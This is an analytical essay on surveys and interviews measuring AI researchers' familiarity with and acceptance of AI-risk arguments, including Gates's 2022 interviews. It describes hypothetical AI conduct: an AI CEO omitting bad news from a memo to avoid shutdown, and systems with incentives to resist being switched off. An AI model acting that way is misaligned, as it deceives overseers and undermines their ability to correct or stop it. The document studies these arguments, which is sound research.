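Over the same period, the share who put the problem among the most important in the field fell from 21% to 13%, a larger drop than chance would easily produce. Scoring the five answers from 0 to 4 gives an average of 2.57 in 2022 and 2.48 in 2023. Conference authors' overall opinion of the argument seems to have changed little after a year of ChatGPT, open letters and newspaper articles about extinction.

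The share of researchers who thought working on the problem today was at least as valuable as other work did keep rising, from about a third in 2016 to 60% in 2022 and 70% in 2023. About three quarters of that rise came before ChatGPT, over six years, while the last ten points took only 14 months. The faster rise makes sense if researchers had started to think that advanced AI was closer. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, their combined forecast of the year by which there would be a 50% chance of machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people moved from 2060 to 2047.

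None of this shows that individuals changed their minds. The field grew so much between 2015 and 2021 that most of the people who answered in 2022 can't have been on the list in 2016. In 2022 AI Impacts also wrote to everyone who had completed the 2016 or 2019 surveys, to compare the same people over time. This would distinguish people who changed their minds from people who joined the field later, but the AI Impacts report on the 2022 wave gives no results for that group.

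### What a yes is worth

The answer options make it rather easy to say yes. Three of the five begin with "Yes", including the middle one, which people often choose when they have no strong opinion. The 86% who said yes in 2023 include everyone who chose that middle answer, so the 54% who chose one of the top two are probably a better estimate of how many were impressed. Russell's name may also have encouraged people to say yes, since he co-wrote the standard textbook on AI.

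Respondents could also say yes for reasons that have little to do with losing control of AI. A researcher who had trained a system like the one in the boat-racing game would know that badly chosen objectives cause trouble, and could call that a very important problem while ignoring or rejecting the part about self-preservation and resources. The survey had no separate question about each step of the argument.

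Answers to another question in the 2023 survey suggest that many respondents doubted that part of the argument. Grace and colleagues asked how likely it was that at least some of the most advanced AI systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits. Only "take actions to attain power" had a median answer below an even chance. Russell was writing about "sufficiently capable" systems, and respondents may have thought that AI would not be capable enough by 2043, so this result doesn't quite contradict him. But it is hard to reconcile with the idea that most respondents had accepted the whole argument.

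In 2023, 55% of respondents said that concerns about future risks from AI were due "almost entirely" or "to a large extent" to misunderstandings of AI research, compared with 59% in 2022. A respondent could believe this and still think Russell has a point, if they meant that the general public misunderstands the research.

In 2016, 74 people described the most important misunderstandings in their own words, and AI Impacts sorted the answers into categories. The answers give a rare indication of what researchers took the worries to be. The most common misunderstanding, named by 13 people, was underestimating how far away human-level AI is at the current rate of progress. Another 11 named the idea that AI will control us or come into conflict with us, 7 blamed fiction, 6 mentioned the expectation that AI will be human-like or sentient, and 5 mentioned the belief that AI will go outside its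 programming.

The last of these is a poor reply to Russell, because the AI in his argument causes trouble by doing exactly what it is programmed to do. The respondents who wrote it may have misread his argument, may never have heard it and been thinking of films, or may have known it well and been complaining about their relatives. Five answers are too few to tell which, but open questions like this one come closer to testing familiarity than anything else in the survey.

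### How much respondents had thought about it

The nearest thing to a direct question about familiarity is one about how much respondents had already thought about the social effects of machines smarter than people. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which Grace wrote in October 2025, prints the five answers with their examples:

- **Very little:** the respondent can't remember thinking about it.
- **A little:** it has come up in conversation a few times.
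- **A moderate amount:** the respondent reads something about it now and again.
- **A lot:** the respondent has thought enough to have views of their own.
- **A great deal:** it has been a particular interest.

In 2023, 10.3% chose "a great deal". On a similar question about when such machines will arrive, the figure was 7.6%.

These examples improve on the 2019 familiarity slider because they describe things that people have or haven't done. Two people who both read an article now and again should choose the same answer. The question's weakness is its broad subject, since the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines include unemployment, inequality and how people will spend their time. A researcher who writes with an economist and has spent years on automation could truthfully choose the top answer without having heard the core argument for AI risk.

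It's harder to say how many people chose the other answers. An appendix to the journal article compares 621 people who had thought very little or a little with 1,113 who had thought a lot or a great deal. If nearly everyone who finished the survey answered this question, those two groups made up about 23% and 42% of them, and about a third gave an answer in between.

However, that appendix must contain a mistake. In one table, 71% of the people who had thought more gave an extremely bad outcome a probability above 10%, so the median for that group would have to be above 10%, but the next table gives it as 5%. The two tables are also inconsistent on extremely good outcomes. If the error came from mixing up the groups, the two counts might be swapped as well, so it would be unwise to rely on the 42% until somebody has checked it against the public data.

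Comparing how much respondents had already thought about the subject with their answers about Russell's statement would be more useful. If people who had never thought about the subject found the problem as important as people with a particular interest in it, this would suggest that familiarity matters little to how researchers receive the argument. Anyone could make this comparison using the anonymised responses.

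### Priority for safety research

All three waves also included a question on how much society should prioritise AI safety research compared with now. The definition covers research that aims mainly to minimise the risks of AI rather than improve its capabilities. The examples are interpretability work done for safety, work on long-term existential risks, formal verification (proving mathematically that a system behaves as specified) and policy research on maximising the public benefits of AI.

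| Priority for AI safety research | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much less | 5% | 2% | 2% |
| Less | 8% | 9% | 6% |
| About the same | 38% | 20% | 22% |
| More | 35% | 35% | 36% |
| Much more | 14% | 33% | 34% |
| Number of respondents | 167 | 263 | 1,329 |

The share who wanted more rose from 49% in 2016 (48% in the 2017 paper by Grace and colleagues) to 68% in 2022 and 70% in 2023. The first rise, of 19 points with a margin of error of about 9, is very unlikely to be chance. The second is far too small to distinguish from no change. Nearly all of the increase came from people who wanted "much more", whose share more than doubled before ChatGPT was released and then stayed the same.

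The shift may have happened earlier. Zhang and colleagues had already found 68% in 2019, although their definition of AI safety left out existential risk. That difference in wording may not matter much, because in 2023 a random half of respondents saw an extra example, about reducing bias in AI models, and it had no detectable effect on their answers. But adding one example is a smaller change than rewriting the list, so it's only moderately likely that opinion had moved by 2019.

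Researchers said whether they wanted more or less safety research than at present, so their answers depend on how much society was doing that year. If society was doing more in 2023 than in 2022, a person who said "more" both times was comparing against a higher level the second time. Unchanged results from 2022 to 2023 therefore don't show that researchers wanted the same amount of safety research in both years.

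Like the 2019 familiarity question, this one is too broad to reveal much about the core argument for AI risk. Someone who thinks neural networks are too opaque to use in hospitals has good reason to answer "much more".

### Why a probability of extinction doesn't measure familiarity

These surveys are best known for the probabilities respondents gave to very bad outcomes. In all three waves, the median respondent gave a 5% chance that the long-run effect of advanced AI would be "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The average fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023, and the share of respondents who gave at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. The median answers to questions directly about human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, were 5% or 10%.

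Researchers can give these numbers without knowing the arguments, though people sometimes cite the numbers as evidence that they do. A well-read sceptic such as Thorstad would presumably give a low number, but someone who has never heard of instrumental convergence might also say 5%, because it sounds sensible for something unlikely but not absurd.

AI Impacts reports that survey respondents who had thought about the subject only a little or very little gave a median of 5% for extinction or disempowerment, the same as the whole sample. Those who had thought about it a lot or a great deal gave a median of 9%. The groups differ, but one could not tell from a single person's answer which group they belonged to.

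Respondents may not even have had extinction in mind. Grace acknowledges that some mentioned other disasters in their written comments, and that AI researchers often seem more worried about things other than extinction.

#### The effect of wording

Small changes in wording can change the answers substantially. In 2023 the combined forecast gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, but a 50% chance of being able to take over every occupation only by 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the second date should not be 69 years later.

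One of these effects appears in the answers about human extinction or disempowerment. Some respondents estimated the probability that "future AI advances" would cause either outcome, and others the probability that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" would. The second is a special case of the first, so it can't be more likely. Yet its median estimate was 10% in both 2022 and 2023, compared with 5% for the general question. Its average estimate in 2023 was 19.4%, compared with 16.2%.

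Different people answered the two versions, and AI Impacts suggested after the 2022 wave that the gap could be noise. The much larger 2023 sample makes that less plausible. Perhaps naming a way for the disaster to happen makes it easier to imagine. If so, some respondents to the general question didn't have loss of control fully in mind, as one would expect if they knew the core risk case only vaguely.

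Critics also suspect that people write 5% when they mean a tiny probability. In a 2023 forecasting study, Karger and colleagues found that college graduates gave probabilities nearly a million times lower after seeing examples of rare events, such as death by lightning. Grace replies in the FAQ that someone who thinks the chance is one in a million would round it to 0% or 1%, not 5%. She adds that only one study has found the effect, and that people who have thought more about AI don't give lower numbers. Her point about rounding seems strong, but the inconsistencies above are reason enough not to take the exact figures seriously, and Grace herself recommends treating them as rough estimates.

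For several topics, Grace and colleagues test different wordings on random groups of respondents and report how the answers differ. They haven't done this for Russell's statement, which had identical wording in 2022 and 2023. It would be interesting to see whether answers changed if half the respondents read the statement without his name, or with a reply to it.

### Whether worried researchers were more likely to answer

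About 85% of the authors with working addresses didn't respond in 2023, and those who did may have been unusually worried about AI.

Grace's first reply is that most people couldn't have known what the survey was about. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. Of the 3,270 people who opened the survey, 492 left without answering anything, but they could see only the first three pages, of which only the third mentions extinction. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, so few people can have quit in protest.

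She also argues that AI safety researchers were too few among the respondents to affect the results much. They are probably more likely to respond, and a handful wrote in to check that their colleagues had been invited. But nearly all of them would say they are particularly interested in the impact of smarter-than-human machines, and only 10.3% of respondents said that. The median also stays at 5% if one leaves out everyone who had given the subject at least a moderate amount of thought.

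This is a good defence of the median probability, but it works less well for the figures that matter here. Suppose that people with a particular interest in the subject were twice as likely to respond as everyone else. The 10.3% would then correspond to only about 5% of all invited authors. If the same were true of people who think Russell's problem at least moderately important, the 86% would fall to 75%, which is still a large majority. But if it were true of those who called the problem very important or more, the 54% would fall to 37%. It is therefore fairly safe to claim that most conference authors see some problem, but not that most see a very important one.

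The reply about dropouts also applies only to 2023. In 2022, 73% of respondents finished the survey. The safety questions came near the end in 2016, and if they did in 2022 as well, many of the 27% who didn't finish would have left before reaching them. Any comparison with the 2022 figures for Russell's statement should allow for this.

Grace and colleagues used public records to compare 369 people who responded in 2023 with 589 who didn't. People in industry were only 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women 66% as common. Authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average person on the list. Women generally expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they made up only about a tenth of either group. Seniority made little difference to how likely people thought an extremely bad outcome was. These comparisons are somewhat reassuring,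 but they have the same limitation as the ones for the 2019 survey.

In 2024 AI Impacts added a link for people to explain why they were declining to take part. Only 12 did so, out of tens of thousands. Two wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research, such as long-term risks drawing attention away from existing problems. Twelve people are far too few to estimate how common this is, but the responses show that some sceptics stay away on purpose.

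A response rate of 15% isn't unusual. AI Impacts cites an analysis of 199 online surveys in which the median response rate was 26%, and surveys with more than 20,000 invitations could expect about 10%. A similar survey of AI researchers in 2025 got 4%. These comparisons suggest that the response rate isn't a sign of a badly run survey, but a typical response rate can still produce a biased sample.

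### The survey's sponsors

Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which both fund work on reducing risks from AI, paid for the later waves. The worry is that the organisers might want results that please these funders, or that researchers might respond because they recognise the organisers.

On the first point, Grace says that money for this kind of work has been easy to find, so there was little reason to please anyone. Much of the money went to respondents, to reduce bias. Readers have to trust Grace that funding was easy to find. It is more reassuring that the team registered the 2023 analysis in advance and published the anonymised data. Ben Weinstein-Raun, one of the organisers, also published a reanalysis with open-source code in December 2024, which AI Impacts lists on its blog.

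These safeguards guard against bias in the answers more than in the choice of questions. Respondents read one argument for worrying about AI and none against, and a sceptical team might have chosen different questions.

In 2022, AI Impacts tried out invitations with different logos and affiliations, including those of the University of Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Every combination of logos got a response rate of 8% to 9% before reminders. Grace acknowledges that this wasn't a careful experiment, since other parts of the invitation varied too. In the 2024 wave, four respondents mentioned her first name in their comments, and two of them said they were familiar with her.

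### The 2024 wave

The results of the fourth wave are overdue. When AlexChalk (2025), in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, asked forum users for newer surveys, Grace replied in July 2025 that the 2024 results "should be out soon". In October the FAQ still described them as coming soon, and by May 2026 they had not appeared on the AI Impacts blog.

The latest published answers to Russell's statement are therefore from October 2023. The 2024 figures would help show whether the fall in the top answer, from 21% to 13%, was the start of a trend. They would also be a second measurement after ChatGPT's release, taken when many more researchers had used a capable chatbot for a year or two.

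## Interviews with 97 researchers in early 2022

In February and March 2022, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers, presenting the main steps of the core risk case one at a time and asking what they thought of each. The interviewees could explain their answers, whereas a conference author who ticked "a very important problem" under Russell's statement in the survey by Grace and colleagues couldn't say which part of it seemed important. The project had a forerunner about ten years earlier, in a series of emails.

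### Kruel's emails to AI experts

In 2011 Alexander Kruel began emailing experts questions about AI risk. He posted their replies as XiXiDu on LessWrong, a forum whose members took the subject seriously. AI Impacts counts 37 experts in *Kruel AI Interviews* and guesses that the series ended in 2012, while *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series* dates it from 2011 to 2013. In his standard email, reproduced in *Interview series on risks from AI*, Kruel said his purpose was to "estimate the academic awareness and perception of risks from AI".

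An early version of the questionnaire included a question about how current awareness of these risks compared with the ideal level. In *Q&A with experts on risks from AI 2*, Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI as a discipline, answered "Not as high as it should be" and named Omohundro among the few people writing about the problem. David Plaisted, a computer scientist, gave nearly the same answer. Hector Levesque thought awareness was low, but reasonably so, because the technology was well behind predictions. Peter Bentley thought the idea was "blown up out of all proportion" and said researchers were well aware of the risks.

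Two others weren't troubled by a lack of awareness. In *Q&A with experts on risks from AI 3*, William Uther replied that most people weren't worried and shouldn't be. In *Q&A with Michael Littman on risks from AI*, Littman complained that people were "hypersensitive". He said that every time he demonstrated a learning robot, someone asked whether it was the first step towards Skynet, the AI that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films.

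These experts were in effect answering different questions. Bentley was thinking of researchers and Littman of his audiences, while Levesque and Uther described how worried people were rather than what they knew. Kruel's later list of questions includes none about awareness.

Kruel asked the experts for the probability that "badly done AI" would cause human extinction, which states the conclusion of the core risk case but none of the reasons for it. The experts had to supply the reasons themselves, and several referred to films. Most found extinction implausible, according to AI Impacts, and Pat Hayes called the idea "ludicrous". Uther, who saw no need for more awareness of the alignment problem, nevertheless described it by saying that the problems would be less like *Terminator* and more like the sorcerer's apprentice, whose enchanted broom fetches water until the house floods.

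One LessWrong reader thought only Nilsson, among the first four experts, seemed to know Omohundro's argument. The reader may have been right, but experts don't put everything they know into a short email. Another of Kruel's correspondents knew the literature well enough to be surprised that no question mentioned paperclips, from the thought experiment in which an AI told to make paperclips turns everything into them.

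Kruel wanted to "raise and estimate" awareness, and he considered it important that his questions introduced experts to the idea of making AI safe. Gates's interviews had a similar double purpose. Littman took part in both projects and was one of two researchers who let Gates publish their interviews under their own names. He had also surveyed his colleagues at Princeton in 2001, and he thought such surveys revealed more about the mental state of researchers than about the future of AI, which would make them useful for studying what researchers know.

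### How Gates found the interviewees

Gates ran two sets of interviews at the same time. The larger, an academic study of 86 researchers, went through ethics review. The smaller had 11 participants, who all agreed in advance to let Gates publish their anonymised transcripts. *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* (Gates, 2022) explains that six of the 11 had papers at NeurIPS or ICML in 2021. The other five were the recommended researchers, mostly senior people whose opinions about safety seemed especially worth hearing.

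The invitation was a cold email offering payment for an interview about how "productive and active AI researchers" saw AI and the future of the field. It didn't mention AI safety, although one of its two sample questions was about the largest benefits and risks of AI. Gates recalled that the response rate for the conference sample was usually below 5%. At 5%, recruiting the 92 randomly selected people would have taken at least 1,840 emails. A few months later, AI Impacts got a 17% response rate from authors at the same two conferences, for a task that took 15 minutes.

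Gates thought the low response rate biased the sample towards friendly, sociable people who had time and wanted to talk about their work, help out or earn some money. These traits have no obvious connection with knowing about AI risk, though sociable researchers may pick up more ideas from colleagues in other subfields and may be more inclined to agree with a pleasant interviewer.

Of the 97 interviewees, 87 were men. The project estimated from graduation dates that the median age was about 30. PhD students were the largest group, with 38 people. About two thirds of the interviewees worked only in academia, and 57 worked in the United States.

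### What Gates asked

Each interview took place on Zoom and lasted 40 to 60 minutes. Gates worked from a script but adapted it to the person. The main questions ran roughly in this order:

1. Which area of AI do you work on?
2. What are you most excited about in AI, and what are you most worried about?
3. What will the world look like in at least 50 years?
4. Will advanced AI ever happen, and if so, when?
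5. What do you think of the argument about alignment?
6. What do you think of the argument about instrumental incentives?
7. Would you work on alignment research?
8. Have you heard of "AI safety", and of "AI alignment"?
9. What would you change about your colleagues' attitudes to AI?
10. Have you changed your mind about anything during the interview?

Answers to questions 2 and 3 were unprompted, because Gates had not yet described any risk. From question 4 on, Gates did much of the talking. Gates introduced advanced AI as a very general system that might be able to replace people in all current jobs, so there could be a "CEO AI" or a "scientist AI". Gates explained that progress since 2012 made such a system imaginable, whether existing methods simply scaled up or researchers had to find new ones.

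The alignment question used the CEO AI example again. Gates imagined telling it to maximise profit while trying not to exploit people, run out of money or cause side effects, and said that researchers still struggle to turn human values into mathematics that a system can optimise. Gates then asked the interviewee to judge the argument that highly intelligent systems "will fail to optimize exactly what their designers intended", and that this is dangerous.

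To explain instrumental incentives, Gates told the story of an AI that leaves bad news out of a one-page memo so that nobody shuts it down. Gates asked the researchers to judge the argument that highly intelligent systems will have an incentive to ensure "that they are not shut off or limited in pursuing their goals", and that this is also dangerous.

Each argument contains two claims. A researcher could agree that an AI will never do exactly what its designers intended but deny that this is dangerous. Some interviewees did object that perfect alignment isn't necessary. Neither argument includes extinction or a permanent loss of control, so a researcher could accept both without accepting the core risk case.

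### Who had heard of AI safety and alignment

*Interviews* reports figures of 76% for "AI safety" and 41% for "AI alignment", which correspond to 74 and 40 people. The project published many results only as percentages or correlations, but few whole numbers fit these in groups this small, so we can often recover the counts. The correlation of 0.41 between the two answers gives the following table for the 96 people who gave usable answers to both questions.

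| | Had heard of AI alignment | Had not heard of AI alignment |
|---|---|---|
| **Had heard of AI safety** | 39 | 35 |
| **Had not heard of AI safety** | 1 | 21 |

About a fifth of the researchers had heard of neither. Another third or so knew only the broader term.

Even the 41% may be a little high as an estimate for conference authors. Gates wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that the five recommended researchers had thought about alignment "uncommonly much". If all five had heard of alignment, excluding them lowers the share to about 38%.

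Five of the first 11 transcripts came from people chosen for their opinions on safety. This misled at least one reader, who concluded that many AI researchers were well aware of the risk arguments and had nuanced views of them. Gates replied that most of the conference sample hadn't heard of alignment or thought much about the world more than 50 years ahead.

The timing of the question may also have affected the answers. If Gates kept to the usual order, interviewees had been discussing alignment for some time before they were asked whether they knew the word "alignment". Some may have said yes because the discussion had made it sound familiar. The project also coded more people than had clearly answered. The first round of coding found a response about "AI safety" from only 87 people, but Gates later assigned a yes or no to 96.

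A few interviewees showed some knowledge of the arguments without being asked. At least six mentioned paperclips, and the real number could be higher because nobody searched systematically for such remarks.

#### Differences by field and seniority

Interviewees who described their area as reinforcement learning, which trains systems by trial and error, knew the terms best. All 16 had heard of AI safety, and 11 had heard of alignment. Only eight of the 16 interviewees in computer vision had heard of AI safety. This makes sense, since a program that labels photographs can't exploit a reward or outwit anyone.

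The project also classified people by the interests on their websites and Google Scholar profiles. All nine who listed statistical inference had heard of alignment, compared with two of the 13 who listed optimisation. The two classifications often place the same person in different areas, and the analysis contains hundreds of correlations, so some of these differences must be due to chance. The difference for inference is the strongest, but those nine people could have heard of alignment through a couple of friends or a good seminar.

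Senior researchers were more likely to have heard of alignment, with a correlation of about 0.27 between rank and awareness. The five recommended interviewees probably account for part of this, since they were mostly senior and already interested in the subject. The 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues over-represented junior academics, so if the pattern is real, that survey may have slightly underestimated familiarity.

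### What they made of the arguments

The published results depend heavily on how one counts interviewees who gave different answers at different points. The project counted anyone who ever called an argument valid as accepting it.

| | Alignment | Instrumental incentives |
|---|---|---|
| People with a recorded response | 95 | 91 |
| Called it valid at some point | 55 (58%) | 55 (60%) |
| Called it invalid at some point | 58 (61%) | 51 (56%) |
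| Did both (at least) | 18 | 15 |
| Called it valid and never invalid (at most) | 37 (39%) | 40 (44%) |

The last two rows are calculated from the others. For alignment, 55 people called the argument valid at some point and 58 called it invalid. These add up to 113, which is 18 more than the number of people who responded, so at least 18 must have said both. The project counted everyone who ever called the argument valid as accepting it, which gives a majority in favour. If it had instead counted everyone who ever called the argument invalid as rejecting it, acceptance would have been no higher than 39%.

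Neither rule is wrong. Someone who says "yes, that's right, but we would test it first" partly agrees and partly disagrees, and a single label can't record both. People can also change their minds in either direction during an hour of conversation. A better rule might be to use the last clear verdict, although this would favour whatever the interviewer had just argued.

Of the 68 academics who responded to both arguments, 44% called each one valid at some point. The main objections to the instrumental argument were that designers would avoid giving an AI such goals and that people or other AIs would oversee it.

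These verdicts look much less favourable than the answers to Russell's statement that summer, when 82% of conference authors thought it pointed to at least a moderately important problem. The samples came from the same two conferences, so the populations can't differ much, but the questions do. It is easier to agree that a problem is moderately important than that an argument is valid and its conclusion dangerous. Researchers also have more opportunity to object in an interview than in an online survey, and presumably more reason to think before answering.

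The coding adds more uncertainty. *"AI Risk Discussions" website*, the announcement of the project's results, reports that Zi Cheng (Sam) Huang assigned most of the labels and Maheen Shermohammed did the statistical analysis. Gates helped with the labels and occasionally corrected them, but nobody checked them all. The coding wasn't blind, so the person deciding whether a hesitant remark counted as "valid" could see what else the researcher had said, including whether they had heard of alignment. The project released 83 transcripts, so two people who don't know the results could independently label a sample to measure how often they agree.

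#### Newcomers and the rest

Researchers who had heard of AI alignment and those who had not accepted the alignment argument at similar rates. Of the 40 who had heard of it, 25 (about 63%) called the argument valid at some point, compared with 30 of the 56 who had never heard of it (about 54%). The nine-point gap is within the margin of error of about 20 points.

The difference was larger between people who had heard of "AI safety" and those who hadn't. The published correlation implies that 46 of the 73 people who knew the term accepted the alignment argument (63%), compared with nine of the 22 who didn't (41%). This 22-point gap is borderline statistically significant.

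In these interviews, familiarity with alignment was only loosely connected to accepting the argument. More than half of the researchers who had not heard of alignment found the argument valid within an hour of first hearing the term, though the idea may not have been new to them. More than a third of those who already knew the term never found the argument valid. This fits badly with Field's suggestion that scepticism may come mostly from not knowing the literature, although having heard of alignment is a very low standard of familiarity.

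Researchers' expectations of AI mattered more. Of the 72 who said at some point that advanced AI would happen, 46 accepted the alignment argument, compared with six of the 20 who said only that it wouldn't. This gap of 34 percentage points is too large to be explained by chance alone. The argument is about highly intelligent systems, so a person who thinks nobody will ever build one has little reason to worry about what it would do. Some researchers may also have called the argument invalid when they meant that it would never apply.

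Opinions about advanced AI were not very firm. Thirty people said at some point that it would never happen, but nine of them also gave a date for it. The project checked four of these nine cases, and in all four the person said "never" before giving a date.

Researchers who accepted both arguments tended to have higher h-indices and to work at higher-ranked universities (a correlation of about 0.37, from 67 academics). The link with university rank may be a coincidence, since it is one of hundreds of correlations in the analysis, but it counts against the idea that only obscure researchers take the arguments seriously. Acceptance did not differ clearly between academia and industry.

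### What lasted

Toward the end of some interviews, Gates asked people whether they had changed their mind about anything. Of the 58 with a recorded answer, 24 said yes, 22 said no, and 12 gave an ambiguous answer.

The 41% who said yes may not be used as the share for all 97 researchers, because Gates added the question partway through the project and tended not to ask people who seemed very unlikely to have changed their minds, especially if they were frustrated with the conversation. If none of the 39 who weren't asked changed their minds, the share among all 97 would be 25%. That is the minimum, and the true share is probably between 25% and 41%.

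At the end of July 2022, about five months after the interviews, Gates emailed the 86 participants in the academic study, partly to request permission to publish, which the other 11 had already given. Gates also asked two yes-or-no questions, and 82 people (95%) replied. Of these, 42 (51%) said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15%) said it had caused them to take new actions in their work.

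The answers to the two questions about beliefs agree quite well. Of the 23 people who said during the interview that they had changed their mind, 18 reported a lasting effect five months later, compared with eight of the 27 who had said no or been ambiguous. This suggests that the earlier yes wasn't just politeness, although people may have been polite both times.

Researchers could report a lasting effect without moving towards accepting the arguments. Of the 47 people who had called the alignment argument valid, 21 reported such an effect (45%). Of the other 35, most of whom had rejected it, 21 did (60%). Chance could explain the difference, but given the second figure, "lasting effect" cannot be taken to mean "persuaded". A sceptic who became more familiar with the argument and came away with a better idea of why they disagreed could truthfully answer yes.

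#### New actions and interest in alignment research

Most of the people who took new action had not previously heard of alignment. Among those who answered the follow-up, 10 of the 50 who hadn't heard of it reported doing something new, compared with one of the 31 who had. The twelfth person who reported new action has no usable answer on alignment. Perhaps those who knew the subject had already decided what, if anything, to do about it.

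None of the 13 people who had expressed interest in working on alignment was among the 12 who acted. This is discouraging for recruiting researchers this way, but the evidence is limited because only 11 of the 13 answered the follow-up question. If each of those 11 had the same 15% chance of acting as everyone else, there would be about a one in six chance that none of them would act.

Stated interest in alignment research was not a good predictor of action. Of the 28 people who had said no to alignment research and answered the follow-up, 7 (a quarter) later took new action at work. Some of them may have started a small project or changed a decision without wanting to change fields. The follow-up had no question about what the actions were, so its results don't distinguish a new research project from a conversation with a colleague.

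Almost all of those interested in working on alignment attached conditions: they needed to learn more about the problem, or wanted a more specific research question or some incentive to work on it. Gates came to suspect that many interviewees thought they were being asked whether they had room in their research for something related to their existing work. This would explain why interest had so little to do with whether people accepted the alignment argument. Among people with a recorded answer to both questions, 31% of those who rejected the argument were interested in working on alignment, compared with 24% of those who accepted it. A further 8% of those who accepted it already worked on alignment.

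Gates also asked about alignment work selectively, mostly skipping people who thought advanced AI would never happen or who rejected the arguments, to avoid annoying them. As a result, there is no usable answer from 68% of those who rejected the alignment argument, compared with 33% of those who accepted it. Thirteen people were interested, which is 13% of all 97 interviewees and 24% of the 55 with some response. Neither percentage is a good estimate of the share of conference authors who would be interested.

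### An interviewer with a case to make

Gates was open about not being a neutral interviewer. *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* describes the conversations as laying out reasons to be concerned about long-term risks. It also compares them to therapy, because the relationship between the two people affects how open the discussion is, separately from how persuasive the arguments are. Gates thought it helped to be noticeably friendly, to know both AI and the safety arguments, and to be a postdoc at Stanford.

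These qualities probably got more out of the interviewees than a questionnaire would have, but they also make a yes harder to interpret. Someone who has spent 50 minutes with a likeable person who is clearly worried about AI, and who is paying them, may call an argument valid out of courtesy. Under the rule that one "valid" was enough, that answer would count as agreement even if the interviewee then raised doubts.

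The interviewer later wrote to ask interviewees whether the interview had made a difference, and some may have said yes to be polite. Gates had also sent at least some of them further reading, so part of any effect could have come from the reading rather than the conversation. A later study by Gates and Burns tested reading material separately.

The study also had no control group. New AI models came out between March and July 2022, and a researcher who changed their mind because of one of them might have credited the interview instead. A fairer test would have drawn a second random group of authors, talked to them for an hour about something else, such as peer review, and asked both groups the same questions about AI risk in July. Gates asked about lasting effects but didn't ask again whether people accepted the two arguments, so the replies can't show whether acceptance had risen or fallen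 even among the 82 people who responded.

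## The objections researchers raise and the replies

Each of Gates's two arguments struck more than half of the interviewees as invalid at some point. Few of them seem to have meant "invalid" in the logical sense, that the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises. In most of the objections listed on the *Interviews* website, they accept that trouble would follow from the premises but deny that events will go that way, for instance because somebody will test the system first.

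The two kinds of objection weaken the argument by different amounts. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) set out the six premises that Thorstad later criticised, all of which have to be true for the argument to succeed. If someone gives each premise an 80% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are, the whole argument has a 0.8⁶, or 26%, chance of being right. If an objection persuades this person to cut one premise to 20%, the total falls to about 7%, but few people would ignore a 7% chance of catastrophe. A successful objection to the logic instead removes the reason for believing a premise in the first place.

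| Objection | What is in dispute | How often it came up in the interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI will never come | Likelihood | 30 people at some point |
| The objective will not be designed that way | Likelihood | One of the two main objections to the instrumental argument |
| The system may not pursue goals at all | Logic | No separate count |
| People or other AIs will oversee it | Likelihood | The other main objection to the instrumental argument |
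| Testing will catch faults | Likelihood | Common objection to the alignment argument |
| Normal development will solve the problem | Likelihood | Common objection to the alignment argument |
| Humans are misaligned too | Severity | Common objection to the alignment argument |
| Perfect alignment is not needed | Severity | Common objection to the alignment argument |
| Misuse matters more | Priority | 17 people |

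### Advanced AI will never come

Interviewees who thought that nobody would ever build advanced AI most often said that they couldn't see it coming from current progress.

In *Interview with cvgig* (2022), a computational neuroscientist gave good reasons to doubt that AI capabilities would keep growing exponentially. "The beginning of any form of saturating function is an exponential", so a curve that will soon flatten out can look just like one that won't. The neuroscientist also argued that every advance takes many separate steps, and that a failure at any of them could limit what current methods can do. One of Field's respondents made a similar point about Moore's law, the trend towards ever smaller transistors. Extended far enough, it would predict transistors shorter than the Planck length, which is far smaller than an atom.

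This is a sound objection to extrapolating from past progress, but it doesn't support the claim that general AI will never arrive. Nobody knows where progress will level off, and it could be above human ability. The neuroscientist didn't make that claim either, but expected general AI to require new technology and take at least 50 years.

Other interviewees thought advanced AI was impossible in principle. They said that human biology or creativity is special, that intelligence needs a body, or that people can't make something smarter than themselves. If intelligence does need a body, people can build robots. Gates replied that evolution produced human intelligence, and that people are in many ways more efficient engineers than evolution. This is a good answer to the claim that only a mind can produce a mind, but it doesn't show how long building advanced AI will take, since evolution needed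 billions of years.

Some people who said "never" probably meant a very long time. Nine people said both that advanced AI would never come and that it would, and four of them put it more than 200 years away. Gates was sympathetic to the objection that advanced AI is too distant to work on now. A researcher in the 1950s who worried about alignment could hardly have made much progress without knowing about deep learning, and if advanced AI were 300 years away, it would make sense to wait. Seven interviewees said they would need to know what type of AI people were going to build before they could work on making it safe.

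The objection was still popular in Field's later survey, where 42% agreed that AGI is "too far away to be worth worrying about" and only 27% thought existing machine learning paradigms could produce it. The few safety researchers in the sample disagreed with the rest on both points. Recent progress has weakened this objection more than any other. Gates's example of the state of the art for interviewees was GPT-3, which could do some coding and some mathematics. Models now do both at a professional level, so "I can't see it from here" is a much less convincing reason than it was in 2022.

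### Nobody would give it such an objective

Gates told the neuroscientist about the CEO AI that leaves bad news out of a memo to avoid a shutdown. The neuroscientist answered that this was "very dependent on the objective function that you select for the system". The neuroscientist said it seemed "pretty ridiculous" to tell a robot CEO to maximise profit rather than people's happiness, and certainly wouldn't do so.

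People often put this objection as "no one will program a survival drive". That is true, but it misses the argument, because the AI in the memo story resists shutdown for the sake of profit, not survival. A kinder goal, such as making the staff happy, doesn't help by itself, because the AI can't achieve that when it is off either. Someone who raises this objection has probably understood that the AI resists shutdown, but not why.

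Some interviewees suggested not telling the AI that anyone could shut it down. Gates replied that an AI able to navigate the real world would work out that it could be shut down. It's hard to see how it could run a company without knowing that.

A better version of the objection is that designers can choose an objective that gives the AI a reason to leave the off switch alone. Gates mentioned related research in which the AI is uncertain about what people want and so has an incentive to ask them.

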